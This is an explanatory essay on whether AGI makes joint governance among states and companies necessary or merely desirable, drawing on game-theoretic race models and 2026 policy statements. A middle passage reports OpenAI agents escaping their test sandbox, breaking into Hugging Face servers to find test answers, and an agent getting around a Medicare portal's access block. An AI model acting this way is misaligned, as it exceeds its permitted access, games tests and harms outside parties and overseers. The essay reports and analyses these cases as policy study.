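# Whether AGI makes collaborative governance necessary or merely desirable

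## What the claim says and who makes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work, including AI research, at least about as well as skilled people. Many officials, researchers and campaigners argue that governments and companies have to govern AGI together. Others think joint governance would help, but that one country or a few allies could get acceptable results without it. The United States government regards global governance of AI as harmful in itself. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how fast AI will advance and whether rivals will keep their promises, and partly due to the wording of the claim. People mean different things by collaborative governance, and those who call it necessary often don't say what it is necessary for.

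### Two meanings of collaborative governance

In public administration, *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (Ansell and Gash, 2008) defines the term as an arrangement in which one or more public agencies bring outside parties, such as firms, charities or residents' groups, into a collective decision. A public agency sets up a forum with formal rules, the outside parties help decide as well as advise, and the members try to reach consensus on a matter of public policy or public management. For example, a river authority might work out a water plan with farmers, anglers and the towns downstream. The paper is mainly a study of when such forums succeed.

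In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) define the term more loosely for AI. They define collaboration in the oversight of AI as "the exchange of reliable information and commitments" between stakeholders, who may represent governments, companies or other established groups. Collaborative governance is the same exchange when it concerns the legal governance of AI. They don't require a forum, consensus or leadership by a public agency, so two hostile governments that warn each other of accidents could qualify. They also caution that more collaboration "is not guaranteed to be safer or more effective" and brings pitfalls as well as benefits, which people who quote the idea tend to leave out.

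From here on, "collaborative governance" means governance in which states, companies or other groups exchange reliable information and commitments instead of each deciding alone. This is Critch and Krueger's meaning, widened slightly to include promises that are not legally binding. Reliability is a demanding requirement. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments have exchanged a commitment, but without a text it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

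Collaboration can happen at three levels. Companies can work with one another, for instance by sharing safety test results. States can also work together, as when American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents. And both companies and states can work with the public, for example through independent testing before a model's release or laws that an elected parliament debates. Someone can think collaboration is necessary at one level and useless at another. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2026 that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and advised other countries to do the same. On this view,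 a state governs AI together with its own citizens and companies and doesn't need a global regulator.

### How much AGI would change

AGI-level transformation means the economic, military and political change that people expect if someone builds AGI and it becomes widely used. The case for joint governance relies heavily on this expectation. Countries usually govern a new product by passing their own rules and copying what works elsewhere, which takes years and depends on mistakes staying small enough to correct.

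Events of 2026 cast some doubt on that assumption, most clearly in computer security. In April the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, as Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, recounted in the magazine Persuasion in June. On 20 November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Two days later Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control alongside superintelligence. (The word usually means AI far more capable than people in every field, but the Trump administration has used it, or "SI", for AI in general since September 2026, which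 makes some official statements confusing.) Anthropic's decision carries more weight than the two statements because it is evidence about an existing system, though only about one kind of work. Bessent was arguing for an American lead, and Wang was making a forecast.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and predicts that its economic effects will take decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building usable products, and both from the adoption of those products by organisations, which must first rearrange their work. Factory owners took decades to profit fully from electric motors because they had to change the layout of their factories. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, countries have time to learn from one another's mistakes, and the argument for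 joint governance becomes much less urgent. Their reasoning applies less directly to cyberattacks, because an attacker does not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt. There they rely on defenders using the same tools to find and fix weaknesses.

### Necessary for which goal

The claim that AGI makes collaborative governance necessary is incomplete until its proponents say what goal the governance is necessary for. They have at least three in mind. One is avoiding catastrophe, such as human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over AI, or a great war that AI helps to start. Another is a legitimate and fair outcome, in which the people AGI affects have a say in its use and a share of the gains. A third is capturing the benefits, from new medicines to faster economic growth.

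Whether collaborative governance is necessary can depend on the goal. A careful developer who was far ahead and able to stop everybody else could avoid catastrophe without anyone's agreement, so joint governance is not strictly necessary for that goal, though it may be unwise to rely on such a developer appearing. If a legitimate outcome requires that those affected take part in the decisions, then some form of collaboration is necessary by definition, and no developer could achieve legitimacy alone, however careful. As for the benefits of AI, a country can sell it abroad without any common rules. The US government is trying this with its American AI Exports Program, which it promoted in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

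People also use "necessary" with different strengths, which the table sets apart.

| Grade | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly necessary | Nobody can reach the goal without collaborative governance | Any possible route without it, however unlikely |
| Practically necessary | A route without it exists, but only at a risk or on assumptions that few would accept | A route without it at a risk that most would accept |
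| Merely desirable | The goal is within reach without it at acceptable risk, but collaboration gives a better result | Evidence that going alone is too dangerous, or that collaboration adds nothing |
| Harmful | Collaboration makes the goal less likely | A form of collaboration that helps without doing the expected damage |

In most serious versions of the claim, AGI makes collaborative governance practically necessary rather than strictly necessary. A parachute is practically necessary for surviving a fall from an aircraft in the same sense, although a few people have survived without one. These versions of the claim depend on a judgement about acceptable risk, so two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether collaborative governance is necessary or merely desirable.

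### Those who call it necessary

Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, makes the strongest form of the claim. Without national and international regulation, he writes in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), "it is inevitable that humanity will lose control" of an intelligence beyond its understanding. He argues that AGI can edit its own code, and that many governments and corporations will each run AGIs that rewrite themselves and interact, producing superintelligent systems that no one controls. He wants the UN General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and to discuss an early-warning observatory, an international certification system, a framework convention and a possible UN agency.

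Glenn defines superintelligence as AI that sets its own goals and acts independently of human control, so anyone who accepts that AGI will become superintelligence has already accepted the loss of control. The claims that need evidence are that AGI would develop this way and that regulation by individual countries could not prevent it.

The Millennium Project also ran an online survey from 15 November to 31 December 2023, in which participants could read each other's comments and revise their answers. The Project's own branches and contacts recruited the panel. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, about 230 answered at least one question. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reported that most participants recognised a common existential threat, and that "some form of global governance will be necessary". But none of the twelve questions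 asked whether global governance was necessary. Six asked what a UN agency, its certification of national licences and the rules for AGI should contain, five asked how effective particular global models would be, and the last asked participants to describe their own model.

Participants showed little agreement on what to build. The most popular model, a body of governments, businesses and other groups working with specialised AI systems, got a high or very high rating for effectiveness from 51% of them. A UN agency sharing its work with existing organisations got 47%, and a decentralised AGI that nobody owns got 45%, slightly more than a plan to put the most powerful chips under international supervision. One participant wrote, "I believe more in private competition than in public regulation." Others pointed out that the UN had failed to stop nuclear proliferation and could not enforce pledges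 on greenhouse gases. They object that global governance would not work, which leaves open whether it is necessary. If it is both necessary and unworkable, the safe course is not to build AGI.

Campaigners for a ban come close to that conclusion, although a ban needs enforcement too. "The only solution is an international prohibition on the development of superintelligent AI," Miotti writes. He sees no technical method in sight for keeping people in control of systems far more capable than they are. Even if one scientist found such a method, he argues, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it, and one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster even if the others show restraint. A reader who expects researchers to solve the control problem and every leading developer to adopt the solution will reject these premises and the need for a treaty.

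Miotti's "international" agreement would need a sufficiently strong group of states, but not the consent of every state. Members would hold back outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He thinks this is feasible because a few firms in a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, also wants to ban superintelligence, but when she shared Wang's essay she addressed her demand to the US Congress, which can bind only those within American jurisdiction.

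Chinese officials support joint governance in milder language. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in September 2026 that countries should form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" to preserve peace and security, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In November Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Both men speak of what countries should do. *China's blueprint for global AI governance*, a commentary from the Chinese news site GMW.cn republished by People's Daily, speaks more plainly of necessity. It argues that no country can insulate itself from the risks of AI or solve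 them alone, "making cooperation a global imperative". Much of the piece concerns equal participation in making rules and access to AI for developing countries. Someone could accept these arguments about fairness and still doubt that a UN framework is needed to prevent a catastrophe.

Other governments come closer to calling collaborative governance desirable than necessary. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that "the global commons are best protected by collective action", and more than 20 national leaders have called for international controls on the most advanced models.

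### Those who reject global governance

American officials have steadily opposed global governance of AI. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to govern AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he repeated Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme of control". His reason, given in February 2026, was that AI cannot lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralized control". In the table's terms, he thinks global governance is harmful to the goal of capturing the benefits. He argues that it is superfluous for safety. He told the council in September 2026 that the United States had itself taken steps to keep AI development safe, and so had no reason to pause it or "to constrain it with new global governance structures",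 according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

Trump gave a blunter reason after meeting Xi in Washington that month: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." This argument holds only while the lead lasts, and it applies only to dangers that a lead can prevent.

The same government still collaborates a good deal. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, on protecting the supply chains behind AI. The State Department declared, "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone" (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). The department was claiming that collaboration with chosen partners is necessary for secure supply. China is not one of those partners, and its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded that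 her country opposed closed and exclusive groupings (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

Five days after the signing, Trump went further and announced an understanding with China itself. "We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us," he told reporters, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an NPR report carried by KDLG. He didn't say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin, so the announcement is weak evidence of a change in policy, but it makes it hard to describe the American position as a refusal to collaborate. The US government rejects a universal body with authority over its companies, but it accepts arrangements whose members and terms it can choose.

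### Some terms from economics and game theory

Arguments about whether states and companies can manage without an agreement use a few technical terms. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the soot from a man's stove that dirties his neighbour's washing. A public good is something that everyone can use without using it up, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. A street lamp lights the way for all residents whether or not they paid for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay.

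An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Where everyone drives on the right, for example, no single driver does better by switching to the left. But an equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than another set of choices would. Two farmers share a well that refills slowly. If both pump sparingly, each earns 300 a month; if both pump hard, each earns 200. If only one pumps hard, he earns 400 and the other earns 100. Each farmer therefore earns 100 more by pumping hard, whatever the other does, so both pump hard and earn 200 instead of 300. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting (here, pumping hard) whatever the other does, but both are worse off than if neither had defected.

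In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. Suppose two neighbours plan to carry a heavy wardrobe upstairs for their shared use. If both turn up, each gains 3. One who turns up alone wastes an evening and loses 1, and one who stays at home gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other comes, the expected payoff from turning up is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, which is better than staying at home when *p* is above one quarter. Both turning up and both staying at home are equilibria.

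The two games need different halves of Critch and Krueger's definition. Reliable information is enough for the neighbours, since each wants to come once he believes the other will. The farmers could know each other's plans perfectly and still pump hard, so they need a commitment backed by a penalty. A fine of more than 100 a month for heavy pumping would make restraint the better choice for each farmer, whatever the other did.

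## Why rivals may race towards a disaster they all fear

Unlike the two farmers at the well, who harm only each other, AI developers can also harm people who get nothing from the product. The main argument that joint governance is necessary starts from this harm to outsiders. A developer keeps most of the gain from moving fast while others bear part of the risk, so it has reason to take more risk than everyone together would accept. If a rival is close behind, it may even take more risk to itself than it would otherwise accept.

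### Harm to outsiders

Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 million by skipping the last round of tests and releasing a model a month early. Skipping the tests creates a 5% chance of an accident that costs $400 million, of which the company would pay $100 million and outsiders would bear the rest. The company expects to gain $10 million and lose $5 million, so it skips the tests. But the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $20 million, twice the gain. The company calculated its own gain and loss correctly but left out the externality, which is the loss to outsiders.

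Two incidents of 2026 had this structure. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from their isolated computers and searched the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. The breach did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data. OpenAI was also harmed, since the agents broke into one of its research clusters and it delayed training runs afterwards. But Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026),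 citing OpenAI's own technical report, says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

The other incident took place on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. A statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information, and the agent got around the block. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Still, the Australian government had to pay for a taskforce and a forensic investigation. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and OpenAI did not inform it until 10 September, twelve weeks later,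 as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

Neither incident came near a catastrophe, so while they are good evidence about who bears the harm when a developer's precautions fail, they are weak evidence about how large the harm could become. The usual remedy for an externality is a law that makes the developer pay for the damage, and a government can pass one without a treaty if it has jurisdiction over both the developer and the victims. This is harder when the developer is abroad, as in the Medicare case. Australia can restrict what OpenAI sells to Australians, and its prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive, but Australia has no authority over how an American company tests its models at home. On this evidence, agreed rules on reporting and compensation look desirable. The argument that they are necessary also requires a potential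 disaster too large for anyone to compensate and a rival who punishes restraint.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6 and loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8. The less capable team wins because it took fewer precautions, and its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

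Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and none of them gives up any safety. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so the larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than corner-cutting. With μ at 2, the biggest possible lead in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

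The paper works out the equilibrium under three conditions. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper describes this as close to the state of AI research at the time, when groups knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. If a team reduces its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), which is the equilibrium unless that figure is above 1, in which case teams choose complete safety.

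If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Weak teams then take the large risks, so a race is most dangerous when every team is weak, because the winner will be a team that took large risks.

If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, and this stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The leader therefore lowers its safety to that level and no further. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.3 and wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

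Putting μ = 2 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk. In this table, so does each additional piece of information. A team that doesn't know where it stands sets its precautions for an average race, but once it knows that a rival is just behind, it has a reason to drop those precautions. Additional teams also raise the risk here, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. A larger field then makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking large risks. At μ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the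 risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

In this model, rivals who tell each other how far they have got, but promise nothing, can make a disaster more likely, which is awkward for advocates of collaborative governance. The United States and China may be in this position, with only a small gap in capability (Δ) between them. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Armstrong and colleagues themselves favour merging teams, building trust and agreeing to leave the equilibrium, and they admit that secrecy about capabilities would make such agreements harder to reach.

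These results depend on several assumptions. The model assumes that precautions only slow a team down. If customers refuse to buy unreliable systems, or if a system has to be controllable to be useful, then safety work also helps a team compete, and the pressure to drop it weakens. The model's teams can learn about each other's capabilities but can't inspect each other's precautions or make binding promises, so the warning about information doesn't apply to inspections that show a rival is being careful. The model also leaves out everyone except the teams, so it probably understates the harm of a given level of risk. Nobody has measured μ or *e*, so the percentages show the direction of each effect but can't serve as forecasts.

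### How the size of the danger changes the game

A smaller example shows what kind of agreement the racers would need. Two developers compete for a prize worth 10. If both are careful, they share it and get 5 each. If only one is hasty, it takes the whole prize. If both are hasty, each has an even chance of winning it. Haste by one or both causes a disaster with probability *p*, in which case neither gets the prize and each loses 40. A lone hasty developer's expected payoff is therefore 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*.

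| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Hasty against a careful rival | Careful against a hasty rival | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 7.5 | −2 | 2.75 |
| 20% | 5 | 0 | −8 | −4 |

At 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gets 7.5 from haste and 5 from care if its rival is careful, or 2.75 from haste and −2 from care if its rival is hasty. Both therefore rush and get 2.75 each, although both could have had 5 by being careful. Like the farmers, they need enforcement. A penalty of more than 2.5 for haste would make joint care an equilibrium, and one of more than 4.75 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did.

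When *p* is 20%, the game becomes an assurance game. Rushing against a careful rival now yields 0, so neither side wants to break a working agreement and no penalty is needed. But mutual haste remains an equilibrium, because a developer who expects the other to rush loses 8 by being careful and only 4 by rushing too. Being careful is better only if the chance that the rival will be careful is above four in nine, or about 44%. The game changes at *p* = 10%, above which the developers no longer need enforcement, only enough confidence in each other.

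*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, reaches the same conclusion with a more general model. Let *A* be the value of being first, *B* the value of being second, and *x* the chance that a careful country still comes first against a hasty one. A country facing a careful rival then gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by being hasty. If this gain exceeds the shared harm from haste, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the paper calls a coordination game, where both countries accelerating is still an equilibrium. If the loser can easily copy the winner's system, *B* is close to *A*, and a country gains almost nothing by being hasty.

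The worse a disaster is compared with winning, the less dangerous haste has to be to turn the race into an assurance game. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares building AI alone with nobody building it. If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make the race an assurance game, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post adds that fear of losing the race doesn't change this threshold. That is correct, but the fear does raise the amount of trust required. Suppose that in the two-developer example the loser of the race also suffers a loss of 20, perhaps because the winner dominates it. At a 20% chance of disaster, neither side gains by breaking an agreement, as before, but each now has to be about 71% confident that the other will be careful, instead of 44%.

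Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to states and call the result a "trust dilemma". They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to be extremely dangerous, because the race could lead to a great-power war or a loss of control. Counting war among the dangers makes it more likely that the race is an assurance game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

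These models mostly assume that both sides see the same danger. If they don't, the less worried side decides the outcome. Suppose one developer in the example believes that *p* is 5% and the other believes it is 20%. The first rushes whatever the second does. The second knows this and expects −8 if it holds back and −4 if it rushes, so it rushes too, though it would gladly have kept an agreement. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore do more good than shared evidence about progress, at least if the evidence is alarming. If it instead persuaded both sides that the danger was 5%, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

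Abraham and colleagues also assume that one hasty developer is enough to create the whole risk. This assumption is why mutual haste remains an equilibrium at every level of danger short of certainty, since a developer who joins a rival's rush adds nothing to the risk. If a second hasty developer doubled the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, joining the rush would leave a developer with −13, compared with −8 for staying careful, and mutual haste would no longer be an equilibrium. It also stops being one at a high enough level of danger if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. A good part of the case for necessity therefore depends on how many reckless developers it takes to cause a disaster, which is a technical question.

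### A disaster that drops out of the decision

One might still expect a large enough disaster to frighten both sides into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't once the race is under way. In his model two states are each able to deploy AGI, and the one that does so first takes everything. The system has a value *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, each side loses *D*. The two payoffs are

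- for the side that deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the side that comes second: −(1 − π)*D*

Both payoffs include the same term for the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels when a state compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose a system's value, *V*, is 10, it costs 1 to deploy, it is safe with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 40 in a disaster. The first mover can then expect −1 and the second −8, so each state wants to go first even though it expects to lose by doing so. If each side would lose 80 instead, the payoffs fall to −9 and −16, but the advantage of going first is still 7. Deployment would be worthwhile for the first mover only if *V* were above 11.25 with the smaller disaster or 21.25 with the larger one, but the race makes it attractive from 1.25 upwards in both cases. Tan calls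 the range between the race threshold and the higher one the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse. A planner who counted both sides' losses would need *V* to reach 21.25 even with the smaller disaster.

The size of the disaster cancels out completely, but its probability still has some effect, because an unsafe system is also less likely to deliver the prize. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the value at which racing becomes attractive would rise from 1.25 to 2.

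Tan's argument depends on his assumption that if a state waits, its rival will deploy anyway, so "nobody deploys", with a payoff of 0, is never among the options. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, the side that holds back can expect peace to continue, so the harm from a war counts only against striking. Tan contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice before the race starts. The two results are compatible. In the two-developer example, the harm from a disaster also cancels out for a developer who is sure that the other is rushing, but it counts in full for one who is sure that the other is careful. Tan places the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region on a diagram, but he doesn't estimate *V*, *D* or π from data. If the two governments still think they can persuade each other to wait, his result doesn't yet apply to them.

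The cancellation also requires each side to think the other equally safe. A state that trusts its own precautions more has an additional incentive to go first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. A worse potential disaster then speeds up the race, and the people who worry most about it have the strongest motive to hurry. The same formula also implies, though Tan doesn't pursue the point, that a state might prefer to let its rival win if it thought the rival was safer, but few governments or companies talk as if they believed this.

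Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning accidents short of a global catastrophe, won't slow the race by themselves, because they only raise each side's estimate of *D*. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot and delayed its training runs afterwards, without any promise from its competitors to do the same. This is only weak evidence against Tan, because the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems, and harm that falls on one developer alone doesn't cancel out.

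Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is for a regulator to collect deposits and keep the deposit of anyone who deploys without an independent safety certificate. A deposit of 2*D* would make the first mover wait as long as the planner would. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still help. The second is to share the prize. With the numbers above and the smaller disaster, the runner-up would have to receive about 47% of the prize to stop the race from causing premature deployment. A national regulator could impose either rule on companies in its own country. Two hostile states would need someone to hold the deposits, or to make the winner share the prize after it had gained the power to refuse, and the model includes no such party.

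## When self-interest alone can hold developers back

Tan's remedies need someone to hold the deposits or divide the prize, and two hostile states have no such authority above them. They wouldn't need one if holding back were already the better choice for each. In several recent models, it is the better choice under certain conditions, mainly because a disaster would also hurt the developer that caused it. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 allow a rough comparison with real conduct.

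### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research sets a capability threshold that rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk per unit of time, called the hazard, can grow as the gap between that firm and the threshold widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

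Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, time is measured in years, and the firms discount future profit at 25% a year. They start level at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow by 10% a year, and each firm's future is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.10), or 6.67 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 20% a year, but the hazard works like an extra discount. At a constant hazard of 0.05, which is about a 5% chance of disaster each year, racing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.20 + 0.05), or 10 times current annual profit. At a hazard of 0.20, it is worth only 4 times. Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.10.

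In general, pacing from the threshold is at least as profitable as racing for both firms when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). Racing adds 1 − *g* units of progress a year, and each unit of joint progress raises profits at rate α − β, so the product is the extra profit growth from racing. If the hazard varies with the gap, the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

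Even when the hazard is just under 0.10, the firms in this example earn more by racing, although ten years of racing would then bring a 63% chance of disaster.

### Why both firms may race anyway

Firms may not pace even when pacing would be more profitable for both. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. Racing is the only equilibrium when the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Racing and pacing are both equilibria between that value and (1 − *g*)α, and pacing is the only equilibrium above (1 − *g*)α. In the example, these cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.25.

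| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.67 | Racing only |
| 0.20 | 4 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.86 | 6.67 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the point where pacing becomes more profitable. A firm that races whatever its rival does can always secure at least the value of joint racing, so neither will pace for less than that. The upper cutoff comes from comparing racing with slowing down alone.

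At a hazard of 0.20, a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. If it is behind, its restraint makes nobody safer, because the leader's capability determines the risk. If it is slightly ahead, it can avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to the speed of safety research, but it loses 0.25 a year in growth. When both firms race, they each get 4 instead of 6.67. The middle region is therefore an assurance game, like the two-developer example at a 20% chance of disaster. The gain from racing can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that will race regardless earns only about 1.5% more by racing at once than by slowing down until the rival catches up.

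At a hazard above 0.25, a leader would slow down even with a rival racing close behind. This is the strongest case for restraint without any agreement, but it depends on where the firms start. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms lose growth while they wait. At a hazard of 0.20, two evenly matched firms would rather wait than race only if safety research could catch up within about two years. At 0.12, it would have to catch up within about seven months. Firms that postpone a pause too long may therefore find that it is no longer in their interest.

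Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example to 0.04 and 0.10, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.20. A government or charity could therefore slow a race by funding safety research, without negotiating with either firm.

### What each firm has to know about the other

The firms in this model sign no agreement, but each can see the other's capability at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume the reliable information that Critch and Krueger's definition requires, and show that commitments may be unnecessary when firms have that information.

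They then let each firm hide its progress until it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. In the example, pacing holds at any lag when the hazard is above 0.25. At 0.20 it holds for lags of up to 5.9 years, at 0.12 for lags of up to only about eleven months, and below 0.10 it fails at any lag. Hidden progress therefore matters most when the danger is only moderately high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models.

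Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that rivals who know each other's capabilities take more risks. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, and the expected response deters cheating. Which result applies to real developers depends largely on whether a firm that discovers a breach still has time to respond.

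Whether firms stop also depends on how much they trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, treats stopping as permanent and lets each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. In a version where each firm would stop at once if its rival did, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. At intermediate trust the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, and at high trust two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can do harm at intermediate trust, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

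The paper opens with two executives who say they are in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Executives can say this without committing their companies to anything, so the statements are weak evidence of what either company would do.

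### The losses that firms leave out

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society. Otherwise, an agreement among the firms alone would not slow them when the hazard is below the switch. At a hazard of 0.05, two firms that could sign any contract they liked would still race, because racing is worth 10 to each of them and pacing is worth 6.67.

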